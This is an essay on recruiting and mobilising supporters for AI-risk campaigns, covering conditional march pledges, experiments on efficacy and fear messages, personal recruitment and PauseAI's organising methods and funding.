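The best-known conditional pledge in the AI campaigns is *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. It invites readers to promise to march in Washington for an international treaty against superintelligence. The organisers will schedule the march once 100,000 people have pledged, and aim to give at least a month's notice. They say that large marches can be very powerful, but that small ones can send the wrong message.

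By the end of May 2026, 1,056 people had pledged, about 1% of the target, and another 1,896 entries were on a list for news of marches. The pledge count had been 711 early in the year, when the page's designer appealed for more signatures in *Conditional Kickstarter for the Don't Build It March*. At the resulting rate of roughly 100 a month, the pledge would reach its threshold in about eighty years. Growth is unlikely to be so steady, and the surge of interest in September came after this count. The designer had also hoped that passing 1,000 would make the march look possible and speed up signing, and the count had only just passed that figure in May.

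MIRI promotes the pledge by saying that the march will happen only if 100,000 others also sign, "so you can be sure your presence will count". The threshold is meant to keep anyone who pledges from ending up in an embarrassingly small crowd. But if 150,000 people sign, the march will go ahead whether or not any one of them does, and each can still reason that nobody would notice their absence. The pledge is a good answer to people who think the movement is too small to win, but it does little for those who think the movement doesn't need them, except that it asks for only 30 seconds of their time at first.

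Some readers of the designer's appeal wanted a lower threshold. One suggested starting with 10,000 people in San Francisco, and pointed to the Moscow election protests of 2011, where a first large rally encouraged more people to attend the second. The designer replied that a march of 10,000 would take nearly as much work as one of 100,000 and would use up favours from famous people that organisers can ask for only once. Another reader said they would drop everything and fly to Washington for a march of 100,000, but not for one of 10,000. If many people feel like that, a lower threshold would be easier to reach but would attract fewer pledges.

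The critics seem to have the better case. A high threshold protects the organisers from a disappointing march, but a public counter stuck at 1% is also discouraging. It is also doubtful that small protests generally send the wrong message. As a reader pointed out, the school climate strikes began with Greta Thunberg sitting alone, and if her protest had failed, hardly anyone would have heard of it. A series of thresholds, beginning with a few thousand people in one city, would at least give the campaign a chance to find out whether the people who pledge turn up.

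### Whether people keep their promises

The Free State Project is the most instructive precedent, because its pledge did reach the threshold. The political scientist Jason Sorens proposed in 2001 that American libertarians move to one small state, where they could have real influence. Signers promised to move within five years of the 20,000th signature, and in 2003 they chose New Hampshire. The project reached 20,000 signatures in February 2016, when about 2,000 people had already moved. By 2022, after the five-year deadline, the project counted roughly 6,200 movers.

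So even if every mover had been one of the 20,000, over two-thirds of the signers would have broken their promise or forgotten it. That is unsurprising, since some had signed more than a decade earlier and had since found jobs, married and bought homes. The project still had some success, as several thousand activists moved to a state of 1.4 million people and some won seats in its legislature.

The experiments on turnout give similar figures for promises that were much easier to keep.

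| Action | Said they would | Did | Rough ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marching in Hong Kong, 2016 | 17% | 3% | 1 in 6 |
| Canvassing for a European party | 49% | 12% | 1 in 4 |
| Joining the German climate strike, 2019 | about 25% | 11% | just under 1 in 2 |
| Moving to New Hampshire | 20,000 people | about 6,200 people | 3 in 10 |

These ratios probably overstate how many people kept their promises, because some of those who acted had never said that they would. But the first three rows mostly cover people who told a survey what they expected to do, and people might be more likely to follow through on a formal pledge. If the Washington pledge did as well as the Free State Project, 100,000 signatures would produce a march of about 31,000, and the organisers would need more than 320,000 signatures to get 100,000 marchers. The march's designer expects many signers to mean only that they will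 make an honest effort to come. One reader said they would be free on fewer than half of all possible dates, even with 30 days' notice.

Crowdfunding websites avoid this problem because they can charge people's cards as soon as a project reaches its target. March organisers can't enforce pledges this way, but they can shorten the time between promise and action, name a date in advance and keep in touch with the people who sign. They can also assume that some of those people won't turn up, and set the threshold well above the number they need.

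Pledges are much easier to enforce in small groups, because ten colleagues will notice if one of them fails to appear, whereas nobody will notice one absence among 100,000. *You should come to the AI protest* urges employees of AI companies to find colleagues and "come conditionally", since coverage of ten employees at a protest would be about employees as a group rather than any one of them. This pledge affects the risk of taking part as well as the benefit, because each colleague who comes makes the company less likely to single out another.

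The smallest group is the heads of the leading AI companies. Stop the AI Race, which marched from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's in July 2026, demands that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if every other major company credibly does the same. The writer Robin Sloan says in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026) that he joined because he found this demand so elegant, and would have stayed away from a march with a vaguer complaint about AI.

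The promise to pause is elegant because it takes effect only if every company makes it. No company has to stop while a rival continues, and none can leave the pause to the others, since a single refusal cancels it. A chief executive who claims to be racing only because of the competition has no good reason to refuse. The difficulty is again making sure companies keep the promise, since one that secretly kept training models during a pause could gain an enormous lead.

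## Experiments on messages about making a difference

A conditional pledge is meant to make each person's participation count for more. A message is easier to use because it is only meant to convince people that their participation already counts, without changing the situation. Campaigns often use such messages. Amnesty International put them in 70% of its campaigns, according to research that Anspach and Draguljić cite. Several large experiments have tested the effects of such messages, nearly all on climate change.

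### The largest trial

*A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 messages and exercises among 31,324 US residents. Each took about five minutes online, and a control group watched a video about tying knots instead. Everyone could then take part in three kinds of climate advocacy. Public advocacy meant joining a climate newsletter, sharing a video, and promising to talk about climate change or attend a march. Political advocacy meant signing a petition, writing to a representative and promising to support climate-friendly politicians. Financial advocacy meant donating money that the researchers supplied and promising to leave banks that fund fossil fuels.

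The most consistently effective condition combined group efficacy with the emotional rewards of taking part. Goldwert and Vlasceanu describe it in the paper's supplement, *A Megastudy of Behavioral Interventions*. Participants first said whether sharing a video on social media can help to fight climate change, then read "You are right!" if they had said yes or "Wrong!" if they had said no. All of them learned that 80% of Americans believe in taking climate-friendly action, although many people guess 60%. After further questions, they learned that the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, had advanced climate policy by getting people to contact officials, that donating to climate groups does more good than buying carbon offsets, and that marches can influence regulation. Finally, they watched a video of a march, recalled or imagined making a friend through climate action, and read that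 acting would make them happier.

A climate message that paired belief in success with friendship and happiness raised public advocacy by 10 points on a 100-point scale and political advocacy by 6. An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure and sacred did about as well, and it produced the largest rise in financial advocacy (6 points). Two popular approaches had no effect on any kind of advocacy. One described the side benefits of climate action, such as economic growth and better health, and the other tried to make Americans feel guilty about their country's emissions. A message that paired belief in success with fear and injustice did less well than the first message. In follow-up experiments, neither half of the first message worked as well alone, so it would be wrong to credit the whole 10 points to belief in success.

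The results for letters to representatives were different. The researchers delivered these letters, which makes them one of the better measures of behaviour in the trial. The most effective message for this outcome called protecting the environment patriotic and a defence of the American way of life. It raised the odds of writing a letter by 27%, which would take the share of people who wrote one from 41% in the control group to about 47%. The result hardly changed when the researchers counted only letters in favour of climate action. The best of 17 results usually owes something to luck, but this one is notable because the message appealed to identity rather than impact.

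A campaign that copied the winning script might not gain 10 points, because some participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. They learned that "no" was the wrong answer to whether sharing a video helps, and a few minutes later the researchers invited them to share one. The script also covered writing letters, donating and marching, which were all among the outcomes measured.

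Promises also made up a good part of the score. In the control group, 65% committed to attending climate marches, but only 19% said they had signed the petition on their screen. Signing takes much less time than marching, so most of those commitments can't have meant very much.

There is also no sign that the effect lasted. When the researchers contacted everyone again two weeks later, about a quarter responded, and no message had a detectable effect. Goldwert and colleagues attribute this to the small number of responses. But 8,161 people responded, or about 450 in each of the 18 conditions. That should be enough to detect an effect as large as the original 10 points, so at least part of the effect had probably faded.

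The researchers presented the possible actions in random order and incidentally found that people did less the later an action came. An organiser with several requests should therefore make the most important one first.

### Belief without action

The other large climate trial gives more direct evidence about beliefs in impact. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) assigned 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change to one of 17 exercises or a control group. In four of the exercises, people learned how much particular actions cut emissions. All four led people to rate the actions as more effective, but none reliably made them intend to do more.

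In the exercise that raised intentions most, people imagined living through a bad future that climate action could have prevented. This exercise did not raise perceived impact. Across the trial, 13 exercises increased perceived impact and only six increased intentions. Sinclair and colleagues conclude that changing beliefs about impact may be neither necessary nor sufficient for motivating action.

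Making news personally relevant worked best for getting people to share it. People who wrote short comments on why climate headlines mattered to someone they knew became 16% more willing to share such headlines on social media, and also more willing to share petitions they had not commented on. An AI campaign could easily use this approach by asking sympathisers which people they know would be affected by a story.

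This trial measured only intentions, not behaviour. Participants were also asked how much good an action would do if many people took it, so the four exercises addressed doubts about whether the action works but not about whether the group needs one more person.

Anspach and Draguljić measured behaviour as well as intentions in two experiments in March 2020. One involved 685 young Americans and messages from a fictional campaign against plastic waste. The other involved 852 American women and messages from a fictional charity that supplied school bags. One version of the message told of an individual who had started a successful movement, another credited young people or women, and a third credited the organisation. Control groups read nothing. The researchers asked whether people would sign a petition, request information about volunteering or donate some of their $1 payment, and later gave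 them the chance to do so.

The stories about individuals and groups made people feel more capable, and people who felt more capable said they were more willing to help. But in the plastic waste experiment, none of the beliefs about efficacy led to actual help. In the school bag experiment, the story about an individual raised self-efficacy by 0.9 points on a 12-point scale, and each extra point was associated with a 3.6 percentage point higher chance of signing the petition. The story's effect on signing through self-efficacy was therefore about 3 percentage points.

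Readers of all three plastic waste messages were, however, 8–10 percentage points less likely to request information about volunteering than people who felt equally capable but had read no message. Anspach and Draguljić do not settle on a reason. One possibility is that a story about a movement that has already spread widely suggests that others are already dealing with the problem, which would be free riding again. Another is that people distrusted an organisation they had never heard of.

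### Canvassers who learned the truth

The strongest evidence against messages about impact is *Political Activists are Not Driven by Instrumental Motives* (2025), by Hager, Hensel and colleagues, the team that studied free riding among canvassers. They surveyed 1,184 supporters of a European party two weeks before a general election. Respondents guessed how many of 100 non-voters a typical canvasser could persuade to vote, and a random half then learned the true figure, 16. The party's canvassing app recorded all respondents' canvassing until election day.

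The information changed beliefs but not behaviour. About 15% of the supporters went canvassing whether or not they had learned the figure, and the number of doors they knocked on did not clearly differ either. Whether they expected a close election made no difference. Before the experiment, supporters who thought canvassing more effective had also done more of it. Someone who saw only that correlation would have concluded that belief in impact drives activism.

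The result is only weak evidence against encouraging messages, because the true figure was bad news for most of these supporters. Some 62% had guessed too high, and they lowered their estimates by 14 points on average. Those who had guessed too low raised theirs by less than 3 points, which makes the experiment a very weak test of whether good news mobilises people. It mainly shows that activists keep going after learning that they had been too optimistic, though the data can't rule out a fall of about seven doors per person, a fifth of the average.

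It also seems odd that supporters of the same party appeared to canvass less when they heard that others would canvass more. If they care enough about the result to adjust to what others do, they should also care how much canvassing achieves. Perhaps many of them try to do their fair share, which depends on other people's plans but not on how many voters a canvasser persuades. A second experiment with 1,885 supporters found that telling them canvassing had helped party leaders' careers made no difference either. Hager and colleagues suspect that activists canvass mainly for what they get from the activity itself, such as friends and a way to express who they are.

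### Why the results differ

| Trial | People | What the message concerned | Beliefs about impact | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwert and colleagues, best condition | US public | What campaigns achieve, and the pleasure of joining in | Rose | Promises and small acts rose by up to 10 points, with no detectable effect after two weeks |
| Sinclair and colleagues, impact exercises | US adults who believe in climate change | How much each action cuts emissions | Rose | Intentions did not reliably rise; behaviour not measured |
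| Anspach and Draguljić | Young Americans, American women | Success of a person, a group or an organisation | Mostly rose | Intentions rose with belief; real help rarely did |
| Hager and colleagues | Party activists | How many voters one canvasser persuades | Fell for most | No detectable change |

The effects get smaller as the action gets harder. Five minutes of reading can change what people promise and whether they type a letter on the page in front of them, but there is little evidence that it gets them to do anything that requires leaving home. Sinclair and colleagues describe an earlier trial in 63 countries in which volunteers could do a tedious number task to have trees planted. None of the 11 messages led people to do more of the task, and several led them to do less, including some that had made people more willing to share information.

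The effect of these messages also depends on who receives them. Many activists have settled reasons for what they do, such as habit, friends and duty, so a new fact about effectiveness may not affect their decisions. In Pliskin and colleagues' survey, Israeli activists' willingness to act was unrelated to how effective they thought their group was, which fits this explanation. Sympathisers have no such habits, so the result for canvassers is a poor guide to how sympathisers would respond.

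None of the four trials tested a message about participative efficacy, the belief that the group needs one's own contribution. Their messages described what groups can do, what an action achieves or how one canvasser affects one voter. No trial measured whether telling a random half of a group of sympathisers that a particular team was one person short made them more likely to turn up.

### Fear and a workable response

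AI campaigns make a more frightening central claim than most climate messages do. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed in 1992 that people who meet a frightening message first judge whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they lose interest. If it frightens them, they consider whether there is an effective response they could carry out. People who think there is one try to control the danger, and the rest try to control their fear, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

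On this model, a talk that convinces an audience that AI may kill them and then offers nothing useful to do could be worse than no talk. The evidence supports only a weaker version of this claim. Tannenbaum and colleagues' *Appealing to Fear* (2015) combined 127 papers covering 27,372 people and found that frightening messages had a small to moderate positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour (an average of 0.29 standard deviations). The messages worked better when they also told people that the recommended response was effective, but they still worked without this, and the paper found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

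Most of these studies concerned health, where the recommended action usually protects the person who takes it. Someone who stops smoking reduces their own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do. No action protects an individual from an AI catastrophe in this way, because a marcher is protected only if the campaign succeeds. A campaign can easily show a frightened person how to write to an MP, but it is much harder to show that the letter will make them safer. Fear may therefore work less well for AI than the health studies suggest. In Social Change Lab's trial of AI messages, anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

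Telling people what they can do about a threat may not make them more committed to doing it. *Increasing climate efficacy is not a surefire means to promoting climate commitment* (2021) reports an experiment in which 161 British adults watched a short video about the dangers of climate change. Two of the three groups then watched a second video about what individuals or communities could do. These two groups had more faith in the actions than the third group but were no more committed to taking them. A tentative explanation is that the second video made the problem feel less urgent. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

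The same paper reviews earlier attempts to raise people's sense of efficacy and finds at least as many failures as successes. A video on how individual actions can spread through society seemed to work at first, but it had no effect when the same team repeated the experiment with many more people. In another experiment, a more threatening message about climate change made people more confident in what people could do together, even though it didn't mention solutions, perhaps because helplessness is unpleasant. So a frightening message doesn't always leave people feeling powerless, and a campaign needn't rush to reassure them.

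### Whether to open with extinction

Messages about extinction came last in Social Change Lab's trial. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach et al., 2025) reports the same result from a test with 1,063 respondents, in which messages about threats to jobs and children scored highest. Many AI campaigners open with extinction because it worries them most, but their critics think it is the least effective opening.

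Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death and find it hard to imagine a technology improving exponentially. They also point out that a story in which everybody dies has nobody to rescue, so the audience has no part to play. If so, the extinction message may itself cause some of the doubt about impact that recruiters later face. By contrast, a parent who hears that a chatbot is harming teenagers can immediately think of a child to protect and a company to complain about.

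Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), an American test, similarly reports that people supported six AI policies, including an emergency "kill switch" and stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for a kill switch may therefore not need to persuade anyone about extinction first. Warnings about catastrophe from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives, so a campaign that needs support from both parties should look for other messengers.

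These rankings are weaker evidence than they look because the order depends on the question. Environmental harms came first when Social Change Lab measured willingness to act, but Transformer reports that autonomous weapons came first in the group's research on what makes the public see AI as a threat. Campaigners also need to know which goals people would be willing to act for. Someone who joins because of a data centre's water use may be satisfied when the company builds it elsewhere, which would not slow AI development.

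Averages are also a poor guide for a movement that needs only a tiny share of the public. Suppose one message makes each of a million readers slightly more willing to act but brings none to a march, while another brings 1,000 of them to a march and has no effect on the rest. The first would raise average willingness more, but the second would double the size of the largest AI march London has seen. PauseAI UK's rush of sign-ups in September 2026 came when extinction was in the news, which suggests that the subject prompts at least some people to act.

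Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. People who read about existential risks became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which is good evidence against the objection. But they measured concern, not willingness to act, so their results don't show whether extinction messages recruit anyone. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* has the same limitation, because its experiment with short stories about AI looked at how people perceive the risk.

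The critics are probably right about the general public, at least for petitions and letters about regulation. Their evidence applies much less to sympathisers who already accept the risk argument. These people don't need a gentler introduction to the danger, and talking about water bills instead of extinction would not address their doubt about whether they can do anything. A campaign that opens with a nearer harm should mention its main concern fairly soon, because a parent who joined because of worries about chatbots could reasonably feel deceived on learning months later that the organisers wanted a global halt to AI development.

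### The missing trial

No trial up to December 2026 has tested whether telling people that their participation matters makes them act on AI risk. Social Change Lab wrote in its Manifund funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, that there was virtually no empirical research on mobilising people around AI governance. Social Change Lab's own trial comes closest, because participants could sign a real petition at the end. But it compared messages about different harms from AI, not messages about what a person can achieve, and signing a petition during a survey takes less effort than almost any other political act.

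Climate activists have shown that a campaign can run this sort of experiment itself. For *Tell don't ask*, Shreedhar, Hinton and Thomas-Walters (2026) worked with Extinction Rebellion on a randomised trial that reached over 350,000 Facebook users in Birmingham, Oxford and Cardiff. The advertisements for local climate events either urged people to come or politely invited them, and used different kinds of image, according to LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026). The advice in the paper's title is to tell people, not ask them. However, the trial did not test claims about impact.

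PauseAI UK could run the missing trial with its own mailing list. Suppose the list has 50,000 names and 2% of them normally come to a march. The organisers could send half the list an ordinary invitation and the other half one that truthfully explains what an extra person would add, then ask marchers to scan a code on arrival. With groups this large, they would probably detect a rise in turnout from 2% to about 2.4%, or roughly 90 extra marchers. The trial would cost very little and would measure real behaviour among the people recruiters want to reach.

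### What a campaign can truthfully say

Claims about small groups and particular tasks are the easiest to defend. "Every person makes a difference" is false when a march will fall far short of the turnout it needs. The following claims can be true, and a sympathiser can check most of them.

| Claim | When it is true |
|---|---|
| "You would be one of eight people meeting this MP." | When the organiser has arranged the meeting and the others have agreed to come |
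| "The committee is two votes short, and your MP sits on it." | When someone has counted the votes recently |
| "Without another first-aider we can't hold the event." | When the organisers have looked for one and would really cancel |
| "You almost certainly won't tip the decision, but the stakes are high enough to make the chance worth taking." | When there is a real chance of tipping it and the campaign gives its assumptions |
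| "Nobody knows how many marchers would change the government's mind." | At present, always |

The fourth claim is a weak slogan, but it may be the best one for a sympathiser who has done the arithmetic. Such a person will notice if an organiser treats the optimistic end of a range as the expected result. A message can also mislead people without saying anything false. The script that performed best in Goldwert and colleagues' trial mentioned the Sunrise Movement's success but no failed campaigns, which could easily give readers an inflated idea of how often campaigns succeed.

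Supporters can exaggerate without meaning to deceive anyone. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer describes marching through London in February 2026 with "thousands of other people". The organisers' figures ranged from about 300 to 500. A crowd can feel much larger from the inside, but a newcomer who has read "thousands" and finds a few hundred at the next march may wonder what else the campaign has exaggerated.

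No experiment has measured what happens when supporters discover that a campaign overstated their impact. The nearest evidence is the canvassing trial, where supporters who had overestimated their effect on voters kept canvassing after the party corrected them. This suggests that a campaign can give its activists realistic figures without losing many of them. But the party corrected its supporters voluntarily, which is very different from being caught in a lie, and sympathisers with weaker ties to a campaign would find it easier to leave.

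An example with invented numbers shows why exaggeration is usually not worth the risk. Suppose it brings 5% more people to one march, but if supporters find out, a fifth of them stay away from the next ten. The possible loss equals the attendance of two full marches, which is 40 times the gain, so exaggeration increases expected attendance only if the chance of discovery is below 2.5%. The real gain could easily be less than 5%, since a stronger belief in impact seldom led to action in the trials.

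AI campaigns have more to lose than most if they are caught exaggerating how much a recruit's work will achieve. Residents can see whether a river is dirty, but hardly anyone can check the probability that an AI system will escape human control. Most people who accept the danger do so because they trust someone who told them about it. A recruit who discovers that this person exaggerated has good reason to doubt the warning as well.

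## Personal requests, first tasks and the training of organisers

People who doubt that one more marcher matters may still go to a march because a friend asks them to. They can easily see that the friend would otherwise go alone, even if they find it hard to judge whether a thousand marchers can influence a government. In Olson's terms, the friend's company is a selective incentive, *s*, so the condition *p* × *v* + *s* > *c* can hold even when *p* is close to zero.

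A friend can also change someone's opinion of their own impact. Passy's *Socialization, Connection, and the Structure/Agency Gap* describes three ways personal networks lead people into movements. Over the years, friends and family shape which issues a person cares about. Later, they may put the person in touch with an organisation. Shortly before the decision to join, they influence how the person judges the risks, the chances of success and the effectiveness of taking part. Passy calls these judgements volatile. If so, "it wouldn't make any difference" may be a passing impression that one conversation could alter.

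### Who went to Mississippi

The best-known study of personal ties is about Freedom Summer, a 1964 campaign in which mostly white students from northern universities went to Mississippi to register black voters and teach in temporary schools. Members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three of the campaign's workers in June, as the first volunteers were arriving.

In *Recruitment to High-Risk Activism* (1986), the sociologist Doug McAdam used the original Freedom Summer application forms to compare 720 applicants who went to Mississippi with 239 who withdrew after being accepted. Both groups strongly supported the cause, with little difference in conviction on their forms. The applicants who went belonged to more organisations, had done more civil rights work and had more close ties to other people who were going. McAdam could trace these ties because the form asked applicants to list people who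 should receive news of their summer.

Everyone in this comparison had already applied to Freedom Summer, so it is good evidence about why volunteers drop out but much weaker evidence about why most sympathisers never volunteer. Freedom Summer was also dangerous, so it is a limited guide to a lawful march in London, which a person can attend alone without much courage. It is closer to the position of an AI company employee considering a protest against their employer.

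McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen qualified the result in a 1993 article. They found that a strong tie to another volunteer did not in itself predict who went. Applicants were especially likely to go if they identified strongly with a role or community and the people around them supported that identity. Passy quotes the four conditions that McAdam and Paulsen proposed for joining a movement. Someone has to make a specific attempt to recruit the person, and the person has to see a connection between taking part and their identity. People who share or sustain that identity have to support the connection, and nobody else who matters to the person can strongly oppose it.

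A nurse who worries about AI might therefore say yes to a union colleague who presents the campaign as a way to protect patients, but refuse an equally close friend who presents it as a computer science problem. The nurse might also give up the idea because everyone at home thinks it is ridiculous.

### How much a request achieves

David Snow, Louis Zurcher and Sheldon Ekland-Olson showed in 1980 that most of the movements they had data on recruited mainly through people the recruits already knew. About four in five members of the American branch of a Japanese Buddhist movement were recruited this way. The main exception was Hare Krishna, which recruited mostly strangers in public places.

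Such figures can mislead because they count only the people who joined. If members mostly ask their friends, most recruits will be friends of members even if strangers would be just as willing to join. Henry Brady, Kay Schlozman and Sidney Verba found in 1999 that people who recruit others into politics look for those who are likely to agree. A request would therefore be associated with participation even if it had no effect.

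*The Mobilization Dropout Race* avoids the first problem by including people who did not take part. It uses data on 2,100 potential and actual participants in a Belgian climate march. In line with Klandermans and Oegema's four steps, it concludes that personal networks and concern about the issue play distinct roles at different stages of mobilisation.

The best experiments on requests concern voting. Alan Gerber and Donald Green arranged for canvassers to visit randomly chosen voters in New Haven before a 1998 election, and turnout rose by about nine percentage points among the people the canvassers reached. Letters and telephone calls raised turnout far less. The canvassers were strangers, so a request in person can work even when it doesn't come from a friend. In a 2012 paper, Robert Bond and colleagues described an experiment on 61 million American Facebook users. A reminder to vote had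 no effect on turnout in the voting records, but a reminder with pictures of friends who said they had voted raised turnout by about 0.4 percentage points.

Many people see voting as a duty, and it usually takes less than an hour, so a request to march would probably have a smaller effect than a request to vote. Pliskin and colleagues' American survey also provides some contrary evidence from protest, since invitations from activist friends did not reliably predict sympathisers' willingness to act. A personal request still looks like a recruiter's best single tool, but nobody has measured what it adds to an AI campaign.

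### Joining first and believing later

Many activists joined their movement before they fully agreed with it. For *The Making of Pro-life Activists* (2008), the sociologist Ziad Munson interviewed American anti-abortion activists and found that nearly half had been undecided about abortion or had supported legal access to it when they first took part. Typically, someone they knew invited them to an event at a time of change in their lives, such as starting university or moving to a new town. They then formed firm beliefs through meetings, arguments and friendships in the movement.

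This evidence depends on people's memories of their earlier views. Some activists may exaggerate how much their views changed, because a conversion makes a good story. Passy points out that people also reinterpret their past to fit their present views, which would lead other activists to forget that they ever had doubts. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than Munson's.

Something similar seems to happen in the AI campaigns. Da Rui and Fournes set out the strategy of PauseAI, which Fournes leads, in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. A maths teacher who helped to found PauseAI Australia commented in response that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI. If so, organisers don't need to settle every doubt before inviting somebody to a meeting. But the process Munson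 describes would work just as well for a mistaken cause, so a newcomer's later certainty isn't evidence that the campaign is right. Organisers who invite people early should also let them dispute the campaign's arguments.

*Persistent Political Engagement* (2021), by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, tested whether attending one protest makes people more likely to attend another. The researchers offered randomly chosen students in Hong Kong money to help estimate the size of the crowd at the pro-democracy march of 1 July 2017, which required them to attend. They also varied how many students in the same subject and year received the offer. Students who had received it were more likely to march a year later, when there was no payment, but only if enough students in their subject and year had received it too.

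So attending once did lead people to attend again, but only when their social circles also attended. This is compatible with the free riding in the earlier Hong Kong experiment, where students received only a number. Da Rui and Fournes draw a similar lesson from the sociologist Damon Centola's research on how behaviour spreads. Easy actions can spread between acquaintances, but people usually take demanding or controversial action only after several people they trust have done so.

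A campaign that can afford forty train fares should therefore offer them to a few groups of friends or colleagues rather than to forty people in forty towns. Most of those forty would go home to places where nobody else had made the trip, although the wider spread might look better on a map of supporters.

### Mobilising and organising

The political scientist Hahrie Han explains in *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014) why some local groups have many active members and others have few. Han uses "mobilising" narrowly, to mean getting as many people as possible to do one thing, usually by making it quick and easy. Organising means developing members into leaders by building relationships with them, giving them responsibility and teaching them to use it.

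Han compared very active and less active branches of two American associations and found that the most active ones combined both approaches. In some weaker branches, a few dedicated people, whom Han calls lone wolves, did almost everything themselves. Lone wolves may be extremely productive, but a newcomer who watches one of them write the press release, book the room and give the speech will reasonably conclude that the group doesn't need help.

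Organising addresses the doubt about being needed better than most messages do, because it gives volunteers work that the group depends on. If the volunteer responsible for booking the room forgets, there is no meeting. That volunteer can see that their work matters to the group without estimating the probability that it will be decisive, though they may still doubt whether the group influences the government.

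Comparisons between branches cannot show that organising causes activity, since an energetic town might produce both. Han therefore ran three field experiments, published in 2016, in which organisations changed how they approached people. People were more likely to sign petitions, recruit others and attend meetings when contact felt like part of a continuing relationship. These results are encouraging and concern real behaviour, but a more personal approach is only a small part of organising, and the experiments did not test whether years of training turn hesitant members into leaders.

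Organising is also slow. Suppose an organiser has ten hours, in which they could either email the whole list or train two volunteers. The email would bring 50 people to the next march. The volunteers would each bring ten friends to that march and to later ones without further help. If both stay, they would have brought more people in total by the third march. Someone who thinks governments will make the decisive choices about AI within a few months should send the email. With several years left, it would be wasteful to keep sending emails and never train anybody.

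### A newcomer's route through PauseAI

PauseAI calls its approach recursive organising, in which organisers train the next organisers. Suppose a teacher in Leipzig worries about AI and a friend who volunteers for PauseAI asks her to join. Her first contact would probably be an online group call. PauseAI started in 2023 with weekly calls and a chat server, and its national branches began the same way.

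The next step is a task with clear limits. Da Rui and Fournes say that people tend to stay because PauseAI gives them "real ownership of clearly bounded work" and tries to send them home from meetings more capable and better connected. PauseAI UK has built a website where volunteers can find projects that suit their skills, location and free time, and claim tasks. The Australian branch gives beginners sample emails to politicians and can send an experienced volunteer to their first meeting. For the teacher, a first task might be handing out leaflets with her friend for two hours.

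If there is no group in Leipzig, she might start one. In Germany, a full-time volunteer who looks after local groups plans the first event with people in the city, travels there and helps with leaflets and online publicity. The new group then joins a monthly call with other local groups. The national branch offers topics and activities for the group's meetings, and tries to keep the group going if the leader has to stop.

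Eventually she would train other people. PauseAI holds conferences called PauseCons for this purpose. *One year of PauseAI UK* describes two days of workshops at the February 2026 PauseCon in Brussels, which about eighty people from fifteen countries attended. Within weeks, some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium, and others had started a group of volunteer lawyers to explore suing governments for negligence over AI risk. An attendee who wrote *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* thought the conference's protest attracted little outside attention but was good for solidarity, and came away more willing to take part in such events.

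PauseAI also gives volunteers small grants, typically under €2,000, for projects such as events or videos. In late 2025 it was raising money to pay at least ten volunteers €175 a month. This is far too little to live on, but PauseAI describes it as the difference between a volunteer attending one meeting and coordinating with policymakers.

This route combines the practices of several national branches, so no single newcomer is likely to meet all of them. Chance also played a large part early on. Da Rui and Fournes admit that some groups ended because one or two main volunteers became busy or moved away, and that PauseAI's first team retreat produced no clear results. More importantly, they give no figures for how many people go from the first call to a task, or from a task to leading a group. They say PauseAI could not track participation until it introduced an email tool in 2026. Without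 those figures, nobody can tell whether the approach loses fewer people than a simple mailing list would.

### PauseAI's figures and its money

In mid-2026, da Rui and Fournes reported that PauseAI received about 200 volunteer applications each month, had more than fifteen national groups and had spent under $600,000 in total since 2023. These are PauseAI's own figures from an appeal for funds, and they cover the international federation but not PauseAI US.

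If the figures are right, the federation has spent less than $40,000 per national group over three years, which is very little. The value of the 200 applications is harder to judge. PauseAI gains 240 organisers a year if one applicant in ten becomes a regular organiser, but only 24 if one in a hundred does. The French branch offers somewhat firmer evidence, because it has more than a hundred paying members, who have done more than fill in a form, and has started ten local groups since December 2025.

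*One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance at the British branch's protests has doubled about every seven months since the branch began. At that rate, growing from a march of 1,000 to one of 100,000 would take nearly seven doublings, or just under four years. A surge like that of September 2026 could shorten this considerably, and so few people have marched that the supply of sympathisers is not yet a limit. But a few early protests are a poor basis for a forecast, because attendance doubles easily when it is small.

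Da Rui and Fournes warned that PauseAI would run out of money in October 2026. The organisation needed $300,000 a year to survive and about $1 million to grow as planned. PauseAI continued past October, and its French and British branches called marches in November, as Boero and Mills reported. It is unclear how the federation covered the shortfall, or for how long.

The marches don't settle this, because a branch can keep going while the central organisation is in trouble. PauseAI France pays its own staff. PauseAI UK costs around £100,000 a year and had federation funding only until mid-2026, yet it held its largest march in November. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, wrote on 25 November that grassroots groups were still very underfunded compared with other AI safety work, and that more money would be useful within weeks. Gates is not a neutral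 judge, having founded the American campaign group Humans in Control, but has seen the problem first-hand.

Training depends heavily on this kind of money. PauseAI Australia asked for at least $5,000 on the funding site Manifund to send two volunteers to a PauseCon in London, mostly for air fares, and said they would not go without it. The sum is small, but the rest of the method relies on the training it would pay for.

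### Actions that take a minute

Most sympathisers will never found a local group, and campaigns also offer much easier actions. PauseAI's Activoice lets people send a personalised email to their representatives in under a minute, and ControlAI has a similar tool. PauseAI's first campaign with Activoice produced thousands of emails in fourteen countries.

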